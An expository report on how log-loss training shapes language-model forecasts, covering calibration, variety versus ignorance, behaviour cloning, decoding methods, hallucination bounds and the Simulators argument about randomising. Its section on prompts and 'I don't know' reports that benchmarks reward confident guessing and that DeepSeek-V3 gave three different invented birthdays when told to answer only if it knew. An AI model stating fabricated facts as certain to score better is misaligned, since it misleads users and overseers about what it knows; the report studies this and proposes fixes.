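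| Probability given to A (first kind, second kind) | Miscalibration | Information lost | Entropy left | Total log-loss | Two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.18 |
| 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.611 | 0.42 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.082 | 0.286 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 0.98, 0.02 | 0.084 | 0 | 0.325 | 0.409 | 0.04 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 1.758 | 0 | 0.325 | 2.083 | 0.18 |

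The forecaster who always reports 0.7 is reporting the *base rate*, the overall frequency of A. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "clearly useless" once we know the base rate. They rank calibrated forecasters by *refinement*. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if adding randomness to the first one's forecasts can statistically reproduce the other's. The base-rate forecaster ranks last, and a forecaster who always correctly says 0 or 1 ranks first.

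Checks of calibration alone can miss the difference. In a simulation of 10,000 predictions, Gneiting and colleagues compared an ideal forecaster with one who always issued the same long-run distribution and two whose forecasts were distorted. They used a standard method, checking whether outcomes fell below each forecast's 10th percentile 10% of the time, below its 20th percentile 20% of the time, and so on. All four appeared to pass. Foster and Hart (2022) argue in *Calibeating* that calibration does not test expertise at all, because a forecaster can always make the calibration error arbitrarily small. They recommend the Brier score because its refinement part does reflect expertise.

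Miscalibration is also easier to repair. A follows 90% of the time when the fourth forecaster gives it a probability of 0.98, so replacing 0.98 with 0.9 and 0.02 with 0.1 makes the forecasts ideal. Relabelling also fixes the last forecaster, which has by far the worst score but separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly. It can't help the base-rate forecaster, which groups both kinds of prompt together under 0.7, already the correct probability for the combined group. The fourth forecaster is miscalibrated but still has a lower log-loss than the calibrated base-rate forecaster (0.409 against 0.611), so a better log-loss does not imply better calibration.

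For a calibrated forecaster, the first term is zero and *c* equals *q*, so the expected log-loss is the average entropy of its forecasts. Among calibrated forecasters, the sharpest therefore has the lowest loss. Moving from a forecast of 0.7 on every prompt to 0.9 on some and 0.1 on others lowers the loss by 0.286 and lowers the chance that two answers differ from 0.42 to 0.18. Moving further, to 0.98 and 0.02, lowers that chance again but raises the loss, because the forecaster has no information to justify the extra confidence. Log-loss rewards spread only where the model cannot predict better, and every improvement in prediction reduces the spread, so it is misleading to say that log-loss rewards diversity.

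### Variety and ignorance

A model may be unable to predict better for two reasons. The first is that the answers vary. People asked to "name a fruit" give different answers, and no amount of knowledge would reveal which one comes next. The second is that the model may lack the knowledge it needs. People asked for the birth year of a minor official give the same answer, but the model may never have seen it. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. In this report, they are called *variety* and *ignorance*.

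*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) illustrates uncertainty due to missing knowledge with the sentence "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has essentially one correct ending. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) illustrates uncertainty due to several valid continuations with a prompt after which the model puts most of its probability on colours but spreads it among them, which better training data would not change.

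The best forecast adds the two together. Suppose there are two hypotheses about what texts say after a prompt, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ given the training data. Under the first, the continuation has distribution *p*₁, and under the second *p*₂. The expected log-loss of a forecast *q* is

−*w*₁ Σ *p*₁(*x*) ln *q*(*x*) − *w*₂ Σ *p*₂(*x*) ln *q*(*x*) = −Σ [*w*₁*p*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*p*₂(*x*)] ln *q*(*x*).

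The right-hand side is the expected log-loss when the true distribution is the mixture in square brackets, so by strict propriety the best forecast is that mixture. The two hypotheses affect the expected loss only through their weighted average, and very different pairs can have the same average.

Suppose three prompts each have two possible answers, and call the more likely one A. The first prompt asks for a fruit, and people are known to say "apple" 70% of the time and "banana" 30% of the time. The second asks for the official's birth year, which is 1871 with probability 0.7 and 1874 with probability 0.3, and every text that mentions the year gives the same one. The third asks how a newspaper will spell a word that has two accepted spellings. The paper's writers follow its house style 90% of the time, and that style is the first spelling with probability 0.75.

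| Prompt | Forecast for A | Entropy from variety | Entropy from ignorance | Forecast for A after seeing one real answer of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Birth year | 0.7 | 0 | 0.611 | 1 |
| Spelling | 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.286 | 0.871 |

The two entropy columns follow a standard identity, which *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) applies to language models. The total entropy is the average entropy within the hypotheses plus the information the answer would give about which hypothesis is true. All three forecasts are 70/30, so nobody could distinguish the prompts by their output probabilities or by sampling more answers.

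The spelling prompt has the same numbers as the base-rate forecaster in the earlier table. If a network can't distinguish newspapers with opposite house styles, its best forecast is 0.7 for all of them, which is less informative because the network doesn't know which style each one uses. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with coins. A calibrated forecast of 50% heads may mean that the coin is fair, or that the forecaster can't tell a coin biased towards heads from one biased towards tails.

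Johnson and colleagues' remedy uses the last column of the table. They train a model on pairs of independent real answers to the same question, giving it the first answer as input when it predicts the second. Seeing the first answer changes the forecast only if some of the spread comes from the model's ignorance rather than from variety in the answers. For the spelling prompt, multiplying the original forecast by its rise gives 0.7 × (0.871 − 0.7) = 0.12, which equals the variance of the two possible proportions, 0.9 and 0.1, around their mean of 0.7. Johnson and colleagues prove that this works for any model that is calibrated on pairs. However, the pairs have to be collected, because ordinary text rarely supplies two independent answers to one question. Their experiments used ambiguous images, a synthetic language and a navigation task on a grid, which are quite different from the data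 used to train a model on the web.

A test that needs fewer resources, from *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, gives the same prompt to a larger model. If the larger model is confident, the test attributes the smaller model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. If both are uncertain, the test assumes the prompt has several valid answers, which would be a mistake for a question about an official too obscure for either model to have learned about.

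Ambiguous questions cause a similar confusion. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives the example "Who won the championship in 2024?", which has different answers for different sports. It argues that the spread of a model's answers is a poor measure of ambiguity because it also reflects what the model doesn't know, and proposes measuring the spread of possible interpretations instead. The distinction matters in medical question answering, where a model should ask for clarification if the question is vague but consult a reference if it lacks knowledge. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) reports that the usual measures of total uncertainty get markedly worse when questions are ambiguous.

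The line between variety and ignorance depends on what the forecaster can observe, as Charpentier and Fernandes Machado emphasise. For a model that sees only one sentence, a writer's choice of spelling may be variety, but most of it becomes predictable when the prompt contains the whole newspaper. Also, a trained network has a single set of parameters and does not literally average over hypotheses. It learns to spread its forecast over birth years because its training text contains many officials it cannot tell apart, and log loss heavily penalises confident wrong guesses about them. Nothing guarantees that it will spread its forecast in the same way on unfamiliar prompts. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* gives the example of a model asked to complete "Large language models are" when its training text predates the term. The model's ignorance may then not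 show up in its output probabilities at all.

### What the forecast is calibrated to

A forecast that matches the distribution of text is calibrated to what writers say, and writers can be wrong.

Lightning can strike the same place twice, and it strikes tall buildings repeatedly, but many people believe it never does. Suppose that 60% of the texts that address whether it can give the wrong answer and 40% give the right one. The forecast with the lowest expected log-loss then gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.6. This forecast matches the texts exactly, but it places 0.6 confidence in an answer that is never correct. More training on the same texts would only bring a model's forecast closer to 0.6.

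Calibration to the texts and calibration to the truth can agree over a large set of questions. If the majority is right on 60% of the questions where texts split 60/40, a forecast that matches the texts is also calibrated to the truth. Log-loss does nothing to make this happen. If the majority is right on 95% of such questions, the forecast is underconfident about the facts, and if it is right on 30%, the forecast is overconfident. How often the majority is right depends on the writers, and presumably differs between arithmetic and folklore.

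The training objective treats disagreement among writers as variety, just like their different choices of fruit. The network may well have learned enough physics to work out the right answer about lightning. But if the prompt looks like one that people answer wrongly 60% of the time, giving the right answer more than 40% probability would raise the network's expected loss. A different prompt, such as the opening of a physics lecture, has a different distribution of continuations and therefore a different best forecast.

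### Imitating writers who know more or less

*Behaviour cloning* means training a model on human demonstrations with log-loss. In the Alignment Forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*, Leo Gao argues that this produces the wrong level of confidence because the human may know more or less than the model.

Suppose a model imitates a human who knows more than it does. A human with plenty of common sense rarely needs to ask questions about it. A model with less should ask more often, but if it imitates the human, it asks at the human's rate. When it doesn't ask, it still has to act as the human would, even though the human acted on information the model lacks. Gao shows in a footnote that if *h* is the missing fact, the model's distribution over actions is P(*x*) = Σ P(*x*|*h*) P(*h*), so sampling from it is equivalent to drawing a value of *h* at random from the model's beliefs and then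 acting as if that value had been observed. Someone reading the output can't tell that the model did this.

Now suppose the human knows less than the model. A person who is poor at mental arithmetic often uses a calculator, and a model that imitates this person will use one it doesn't need. It may also collect information and then ignore it, so its decisions are no better than the person's. Gao considers this less dangerous, though it could mislead people about what the model can do.

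In the birth-year example, people who write about the official have usually looked up the year, and people who don't know it mostly write about something else. Suppose only 2% of the texts express any doubt. The best forecast then puts 2% on an expression of doubt and splits the rest 70 to 30 between 1871 and 1874. These probabilities are calibrated, and the split between the years correctly represents the model's ignorance. Yet 98% of sampled answers state a year as plainly as someone who had seen the register. If the model expressed doubt half the time, its answers would convey its ignorance better, but its expected log-loss on this prompt would be 0.595 nats higher.

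Gao's claim that behaviour cloning "fundamentally does not incentivize calibration" is therefore wrong about the forecast, because a strictly proper score rewards calibration. The claim does hold for the confidence expressed in a sampled answer, which log-loss trains to match what the writers knew rather than what the model knows.

The footnote is also correct, and the effect gets stronger over a longer text. Once a sampled answer contains "1871", the model may go on to write that the official was 43 in 1914. Raising the forecast for 1871 to 1 is correct when that year comes from a real answer, as in the last column of the table. But the forecast rises in the same way after a sampled answer, which gives the model no new information about the official. A reply to Gao's post cites 2021 work by Ortega and colleagues on such "delusions" in sequence models.

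As evidence, Gao cites the invented facts that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, often produced. This fits the argument, but a badly fitted forecast would also produce invented facts. Experiments by Johnson and colleagues give clearer evidence, although they had a different purpose. The demonstrators in their training data never made false statements or took unsafe actions, but the models produced some of each, as one would expect from imitators with less information than their demonstrators. Neither work measures how often this happens in a large language model.

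The argument probably applies most directly to instruction tuning, where people write answers for the model to imitate. If the writers consult sources that the model hasn't learned, the model learns to answer in the writers' confident tone. Developers could instead have the writers say they don't know whenever the model can't answer a question, but they would first have to find out which questions those are.

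Gao is more hopeful about reinforcement learning, arguing that an overconfident agent earns less reward. This is true only if the reward penalizes a confident error more than an admission of doubt. If a correct answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing 1871 earns 0.7 points on average, more than admitting ignorance does.

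## The forecast and the sampled answer

Log-loss does not reward a model for writing correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines the pretraining loss as the average of −ln *q*(*x*) over texts *x* from the training distribution, and a model's error rate as the probability that a text drawn from the model's own distribution is wrong. The loss is measured on text that people wrote and the error rate on text that the model would write, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Changing the decoding method changes the model's answers but not its log-loss.

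Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that predicting text and generating it have different requirements. Their example is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" and "salad" after "tuna" is predicting well. But if a program writes the whole sentence unprompted, the sentence is almost certainly made up, even if every word was a sensible prediction.

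### Sampling at temperature 1

Whoever runs the model chooses the decoding method. Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no truncation produces each token, and each whole text, with its forecast probability. In the earlier example, where X (0.6) had three equally likely continuations and Y (0.4) had one, sampling this way produces the text that starts with Y 40% of the time.

Lowering the temperature makes likely tokens more common, but it can make the most probable text rarer. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities at each step and rescales them to add up to 1. The first token is then X 69% of the time, so the text that starts with Y drops from 40% to 31%, even though it is the most probable of the four. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would have raised it to 57%.

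### What sampling costs on a test

Suppose a test has many questions, each with one correct answer and worth one point if answered correctly and none otherwise. On every question, the model's calibrated forecast is 70% for one option and 30% for another. A model that samples at temperature 1 picks the likelier option 70% of the time and is right on 70% of those questions. It picks the other option 30% of the time and is right on 30% of those. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it always picked the likelier option, its accuracy would be 0.70.

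With two options, of which the likelier has probability *p*, sampling lowers expected accuracy by (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*) compared with always giving the likelier answer. This gap is zero at 50/50, where both guesses are equally good, and when the model is certain. It peaks at 12.5 percentage points when *p* is 0.75. With more options the gap can be larger, though never above 25 points. It approaches that limit when one answer has half the probability and a great many others share the rest.

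People often choose to give up accuracy in this way. They choose each option as often as it is correct instead of always choosing the likeliest, which psychologists call *probability matching*. In the classic task, participants predict whether a green or a red light will come on, and earn a little money each time they are right. If green comes on 70% of the time, many people predict green about 70% of the time. Researchers often cite this as evidence against the idea that people maximise expected utility. Vulkan (2000), in *An Economist’s Perspective on Probability Matching*, surveyed experiments on repeated choices between two options, and noted conflicting views about what the term means and whether the data are valid.

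Matching might be sensible in such a task, because participants don't know the odds at first and may suspect a pattern in the lights. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) cites a 2008 argument by Gaissmaier and Schooler that matching can be a "smart", adaptive response. But Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, point out that people also match when the experimenter tells them the odds from the start.

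In a 2010 experiment, Koehler and James showed participants ten pairs of upside-down cups, each with one green cup and one red. They told participants that a dollar coin lay under one cup in each pair, and that a roll of a ten-sided die with seven green faces and three red ones had decided which. Participants marked one cup in each pair and kept the coins they found. (For half of them, red was the more likely colour.) Choosing green all ten times earns $7.00 on average, while choosing green seven times and red three times earns $5.80. These were the two most common strategies, and more people maximised than matched in this study, though Koehler and James have also found the reverse.

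Before turning over the cups, the experimenters described both strategies and asked which would earn more. Over 40% of the participants who had matched now picked the other strategy. In a second study, participants who compared the strategies before playing matched less often than a control group. Many people seem to match because the alternative doesn't occur to them. But some people match despite having relevant training. *To maximize or randomize?* (Lo, Marlowe and Zhang, 2021) found that, in an experiment on financial decisions, participants who had taken classes in probability and statistics randomised more than the others.

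Koehler and James suggest that people match because they answer a different question from the one they were asked. Anyone who hears about the die expects seven greens and three reds in ten rolls, which would be the right answer if the experimenter had asked how many greens to expect. Participants then use this expectation as a plan for their guesses, which costs them money. In the terms used here, they have a good forecast and sample their answers from it. A language model sampled at temperature 1 does the same, but the person who set the temperature made that choice.

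### When the likeliest text is a bad one

Always choosing the more likely option is the right policy when each correct guess earns a point, but it can be a poor way to write.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and we toss it 100 times. The most likely sequence, or mode, is 100 heads, but its probability is only 0.7¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁶, so we would almost certainly never see it. Any particular sequence of 70 heads and 30 tails is about 100 billion times less likely. But there are about 3 × 10²⁵ such sequences, and together they have a probability of nearly 9%. About 98% of the time, we get between 60 and 80 heads.

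A sequence with 70 heads has a log-loss of 61.1 nats under the correct forecast, which equals the entropy of 100 tosses. The sequence of 100 heads has a log-loss of only 35.7 nats. Information theorists call a sequence *typical* when its log-loss per toss is close to the entropy per toss, and long random sequences are almost always typical. Naming 100 heads is the better choice when a prize depends on guessing the exact sequence, but sampling is better for producing a realistic record of the tosses.

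Greedy decoding from a perfect forecast of this coin would write "heads" 100 times, and decoding methods that search for likely text can produce similar repetition in language. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 openings of web documents using several decoding methods. When they used beam search on a story about unicorns in the Andes, the model got stuck repeating the name of a Mexican university. When beam search kept 64 or more partial texts at each step, it tended to stop right after the prompt. They also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats, so a loop reinforces itself. The model assigned human-written text a lower probability than the beam-search text, and that probability varied sharply from word to word.

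Sampling at temperature 1 had the opposite problem, producing continuations that were less probable than human text and often incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues argued that generated text should be about as probable as human text. Top-p sampling, which they introduced as *nucleus sampling*, came closest. Its advantage over top-k is that the number of tokens it keeps can vary. Hundreds of next words are reasonable after some contexts and only one or two after others, so any fixed number will sometimes exclude good words and sometimes include bad ones.

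The incoherent samples show that GPT-2's forecasts were wrong, because samples from a perfect forecast would be just as probable, on average, as human text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence to excess probability in the tail. The repetitive beam-search text is much weaker evidence of a fault in the forecast, because even a perfect model's most probable long text may be as unlike ordinary writing as 100 heads is unlike an ordinary series of tosses.

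Translation seems a better case for the mode, since the source sentence leaves much less freedom. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds a translation model's most probable output. Adding a word to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so the search can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences to translate into German. The table's third column gives the share of sentences for which a method missed the most probable translation.

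| Method | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search (10 candidates) | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the model's most probable translation (its mode) was empty, an end marker with no words before it. The mode was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. Beam search gave good translations because it failed to find the mode. A larger model did better, but its mode was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

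Stahlberg and Byrne call this a massive failure of the model. It is an error, since human translators don't leave sentences blank, but the error in the forecast may be small. Suppose a good translation has 40 tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in 7,500. If the model gives the empty translation a probability of 1 in 1,000, the empty translation is about 7.5 times as probable. Yet taking that 0.001 proportionally from the real translations adds only 0.001 nats to the expected log-loss of the whole sentence, and only one sampled translation in a thousand would be blank. A forecast can therefore be very close to the optimum even when its most probable output is useless. Longer sentences are more at risk, because each additional token lowers the probability of any one good translation.

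Later work has therefore looked beyond the single most probable output. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) confirms that translation models commonly rank the empty string first, and proposes judging them by a set of top-ranked translations and by random samples. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains why truncation works. It proves that dropping every token below a certain probability threshold can guarantee that the remaining tokens all have nonzero probability under the true distribution. If a forecast never overstates a token's probability by more than 0.001, for example, any token with a forecast above 0.001 must be one that writers sometimes use. The guarantee covers which tokens can appear, but not how often. Truncation also removes rare tokens that were good.

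### "Probably"

For a question of fact, a third option is to put the uncertainty into the answer. *Mysteries of mode collapse* is a post about text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model whose sampled answers varied surprisingly little. (The post originally attributed this to RLHF, but according to a later correction, OpenAI did not train this model with RLHF.) A commenter on the post argues that such a model should do what the user asked as well as it can, not sample from possible worlds. If a user asks whether X is true and the model's probability is 80%, it should answer "Probably" every time, instead of "Yes" in 80% of samples and "No" in 20%.

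This is a good objection to sampling answers to factual questions. Over many such questions, a user who relies on a single sampled "Yes" or "No" will be right 68% of the time, compared with 80% if the model always gives the likelier answer. Answering "Probably" is better still, because a user who needs to be 90% sure will then know to look the answer up. The user could also estimate the probability by asking fifty times and counting the answers, but hardly anyone will.

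The objection applies to ignorance, not to variety. A novelist who asks for a character's name would rather see several names than "probably Anna". The comment accepts that variety is sometimes useful, for instance when a user picks a favourite from several drafts. It also mentions programs that have a model reason through a problem several times and take a majority vote. This can work because many different texts may lead to the same answer. In the example with X and Y, suppose all three texts that start with X reach the same conclusion. That conclusion has a probability of 0.6, although the most likely single text starts with Y. A vote among many samples would find the more likely conclusion, while an exact search for the most likely text would miss it.

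The comment also concedes that, in practice, a weaker model may learn to answer "Yes" every time instead of "Probably", which hides its uncertainty completely. Log-loss on ordinary text doesn't solve this, because it trains a model to express doubt only as often as writers do, which was 2% of the time for the official's birth year.

### Why calibrated models make things up

If a model samples its answers and seldom expresses doubt, some of its statements will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove a lower limit on how many. Their theorem concerns *factoids*, arbitrary pieces of information such as who ate what for lunch on a given day, which nobody can work out from general rules. It rests on four main assumptions:

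1. Each document contains at most one factoid.
2. The training documents are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and everything in them is true.
3. Far more factoids are false than true.
4. The training data give no reason to think any one unseen factoid is likelier than another.

In the basic version, the model also writes without a prompt. Kalai and Vempala call it calibrated if the factoids to which it gives a probability of *z* have an average probability of *z* in real documents. This is the notion that Haghtalab and colleagues used, calibration over the outcomes of a single distribution, except that here the outcomes are facts, however a writer words them. With *n* training documents, the theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

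rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids / false factoids) − 7/√*n*.

The first term on the right is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by *n*. It comes from a method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. For example, if a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

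Suppose a model trains on a million posts about people's lunches, and 200,000 of them report a lunch that appears in no other post. About 20% of new posts will then report a lunch the model has never seen. To be calibrated, the model must put at least about 20% of its probability on unseen lunches. It can't distinguish real unseen lunches from invented ones, and far more are invented, so nearly all of that 20% goes to invented lunches. If there are a million invented lunches for every real one, the last two terms of the bound add up to less than 0.01, which hardly affects the result.

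The model could avoid falsehoods by repeating training posts word for word. It would then put 100% of its probability on lunches that account for only 80% of new posts, so its miscalibration would be at least 0.2, and the theorem would no longer imply that it makes false statements. But its log-loss on new posts would be infinite, because it would give some of them zero probability. Log-loss therefore pushes a model to spread some probability over facts it hasn't seen, which leads it to make false statements when sampled.

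This is consistent with the proof that log-loss is lowest at the true distribution. If every real document is true, a forecast equal to the true distribution gives falsehoods no probability. But a model can't find that forecast from a limited number of posts, and Kalai and colleagues note that finding it would take a prohibitive amount of data. The false statements come from the gap between the optimum and what training can reach, which is the subject of premise 2.

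Despite the title of their paper, Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that false statements are inevitable. Their theorem gives no statistical reason for a model to get arithmetic wrong, since arithmetic follows rules. It also doesn't explain why models invent references to articles, because most articles appear many times on the web, in other papers' reference lists and on their authors' pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may cause the invented references. Another limitation is that a "fact" in this framework is just anything that the document distribution can produce, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it produced a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a correct one. Kalai and Vempala chose this definition to keep the notation simple, and maintain that defining truth separately would not change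 the results.

### Prompts and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". Their proof turns the model into a classifier that sorts true statements from false ones. The classifier receives, with equal chance, either a true text from the training distribution or one of *N* possible falsehoods picked at random. It accepts the text as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/*N*.

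The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. It may accept a falsehood. Each falsehood it accepts has more than 1/*N* of the model's probability, so the share of falsehoods it accepts is smaller than the probability the model gives them. Or it may reject a truth. If the model is calibrated at the threshold, the texts below it have the same total probability under the model as in the training distribution. Truths are few and each has at most 1/*N* there, so most of this probability is on falsehoods. Adding the two together gives

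error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − (number of truths / number of falsehoods) − miscalibration.

The last term, the miscalibration, is small because a model at a minimum of log-loss should have none. Suppose we multiplied all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor and then rescaled the distribution to add up to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that the miscalibration equals the rate at which this would change the log-loss. If that rate weren't zero, a small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss.

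The bound means that a calibrated base model makes mistakes wherever it can't recognise them. For arbitrary facts, the minimum error rate is again close to the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also cite work showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

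Post-training could in principle remove these errors by teaching a model to answer "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, but it hasn't done so. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a chatbot, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests developers use to compare models, most of which give points only for correct answers. On such tests, guessing beats saying "I don't know", as it did for the official's birth year. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but may still have ranked it below an answer with invented facts. These results show that the tests reward guessing, but not how much of the problem they cause. Kalai and colleagues also did not test whether different grading would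 produce more honest models.

They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, with 0 points for "I don't know". Answering then raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *t*. For the official's birth year, where the model's best guess is 1871 with probability 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point. Guessing 1871 earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the model should guess. A threshold of 0.75 means a penalty of 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), and guessing earns 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 on average, so the model should answer "I don't know". It should not sample at either threshold, because answering 1871 and 1874 in proportion to the forecast would earn an average of 0.16 points at the lower threshold and lose 0.68 at the higher one.

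## Whether an expected-utility maximiser would randomise

Under either marking scheme for the official's birth year, one fixed response scores higher on average than sampling from the forecast. In the LessWrong post *Simulators* (2022), janus argued from this kind of contrast. Log-loss spreads out a model's output more when the next token is uncertain, while expected-utility maximisers do not respond to uncertainty in that way. janus concluded that a distribution of text can specify behaviour that a *utility function*, which scores how good each outcome is, cannot.

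### The argument in *Simulators*

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom started working on AI safety in the early 2000s, before there were any powerful systems to study, so they had to guess how future systems would be motivated. One possibility was the *agent*, an AI that pursues a built-in goal without further human intervention.

janus argued that GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, did not fit this description. They compared the network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to things that obey those laws. A character can have a goal, but the same network would just as readily continue the story of a character with the opposite goal. janus called the network a *simulator* and the characters *simulacra*.

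The post gives four reasons why a utility function describes GPT's training text badly. People in the text rarely pursue their goals optimally. Different passages record people with conflicting goals. Many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are not actions taken towards a goal. Finally, when the next token is uncertain, log-loss favours a probabilistic output, whereas "Utility maximizers aren't supposed to become more stochastic in response to uncertainty."

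The first three reasons are about how compactly a utility function could summarise the text. janus concedes that anything can trivially count as a utility maximiser, so these are matters of degree. The fourth is a mathematical claim that we can check.

### Why a mixture is never the only best choice

Suppose a system produces output *x* with probability *q*(*x*), and that this output has utility *u*(*x*). If the utility depends on something the system doesn't know, such as the year in the register, *u*(*x*) is the average over the possibilities, weighted by their probabilities. The expected utility is then

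Σ *q*(*x*) *u*(*x*).

This expression is linear in the output probabilities, so moving one percentage point from B to A changes it by the same amount whatever the starting probabilities. Let *M* be the highest utility of any output, which exists because there are finitely many texts up to a given length. A weighted average of the utilities cannot exceed *M*, and it equals *M* only if all the weight is on outputs with utility *M*.

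The system can therefore always maximise expected utility by producing the same best output every time. A mixture does as well only if all the outputs in it are tied for best, and then any mixture of them does equally well.

In the running example, giving A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is optimal only if A and B have the same utility and nothing else has a higher one. But then always giving A is also optimal, and so is choosing between A and B with a fair coin. No utility function over single outputs makes 70/30 the only optimal choice. A function that gives every text the same utility is compatible with 70/30, but also with any other behaviour.

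Uncertainty makes no difference, because it affects only *u*(*x*). The table compares a system that earns one point for guessing the next token correctly with one whose forecast of that token is scored by log-loss.

| True probability of A | Best probability of guessing A | Best forecast for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | any | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

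The guesser always chooses A, whether A's probability is 0.99 or 0.51, and always chooses the other answer once that probability drops below 0.5, while the forecast changes gradually with the probability.

Log-loss can have a single optimum at 70/30 because the expected loss, −0.7 ln *q*(A) − 0.3 ln *q*(B), is *strictly convex* in the forecast rather than linear. Its graph lies below the straight line between any two of its points. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 for A have expected losses of 0.693 and 0.765, which average 0.729, but the forecast halfway between them, 0.7, has an expected loss of 0.611. If two different forecasts tied for the lowest loss, the one halfway between them would have a lower loss than either, so there can be only one best forecast.

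The guesser gains nothing from the same averaging. Guessing A with probability 0.5 earns 0.5 points on average, and guessing it with probability 0.9 earns 0.66. Guessing it with probability 0.7 earns 0.58, halfway between the other two scores.

### Cases in which randomising helps

The proof assumes that an output's value does not depend on how likely the system was to produce a different one. This assumption is false in some well-known situations and only seems false in others.

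Games are the most familiar case. Suppose a courier takes road A or road B each day, and a thief waits on one of them. A delivery is worth 3 by road A and 7 by road B, but if the courier meets the thief, the thief gets that amount and the courier gets nothing. In equilibrium, the courier takes road A 70% of the time, and the thief waits there 30% of the time. The courier then earns an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 by road A and 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 by road B, so any other mixture would also earn 2.1. The 70/30 split is part of the equilibrium because any other split would give the thief a reason to prefer one road.

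The result changes if the thief learns the courier's probabilities in advance, but not which road the courier will take on a given day. A courier who takes road A with probability *p* then earns, on average, the smaller of 3*p* and 7(1 − *p*). This is highest at *p* = 0.7, while a courier who always takes the same road earns nothing. Randomising is strictly better because the payoff depends on the courier's probabilities as well as on the road taken. A language model that suggests passwords is in a similar position if attackers can study its outputs.

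Forgetfulness can also make randomising strictly better. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, described an absent-minded driver whose way home is the second exit on a motorway. Taking the first exit is worth 0, taking the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed one. If he drives on with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

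4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

Always leaving earns 0 and always driving on earns 1. Driving on with probability 2/3 earns about 1.33 on average, more than any other probability. If getting home were worth 7 and missing both exits were worth 2, the best probability would be 0.7.

The payoff is quadratic because the same probability applies at both exits. At a single exit, driving on and leaving still have the same expected payoff. In an analysis published the same year, Aumann, Hart and Perry held that the driver at an exit controls only the choice he makes there. If he drives on with probability 2/3 at the other exit, he should assign probability 0.6 to being at the first exit. Driving on is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6.

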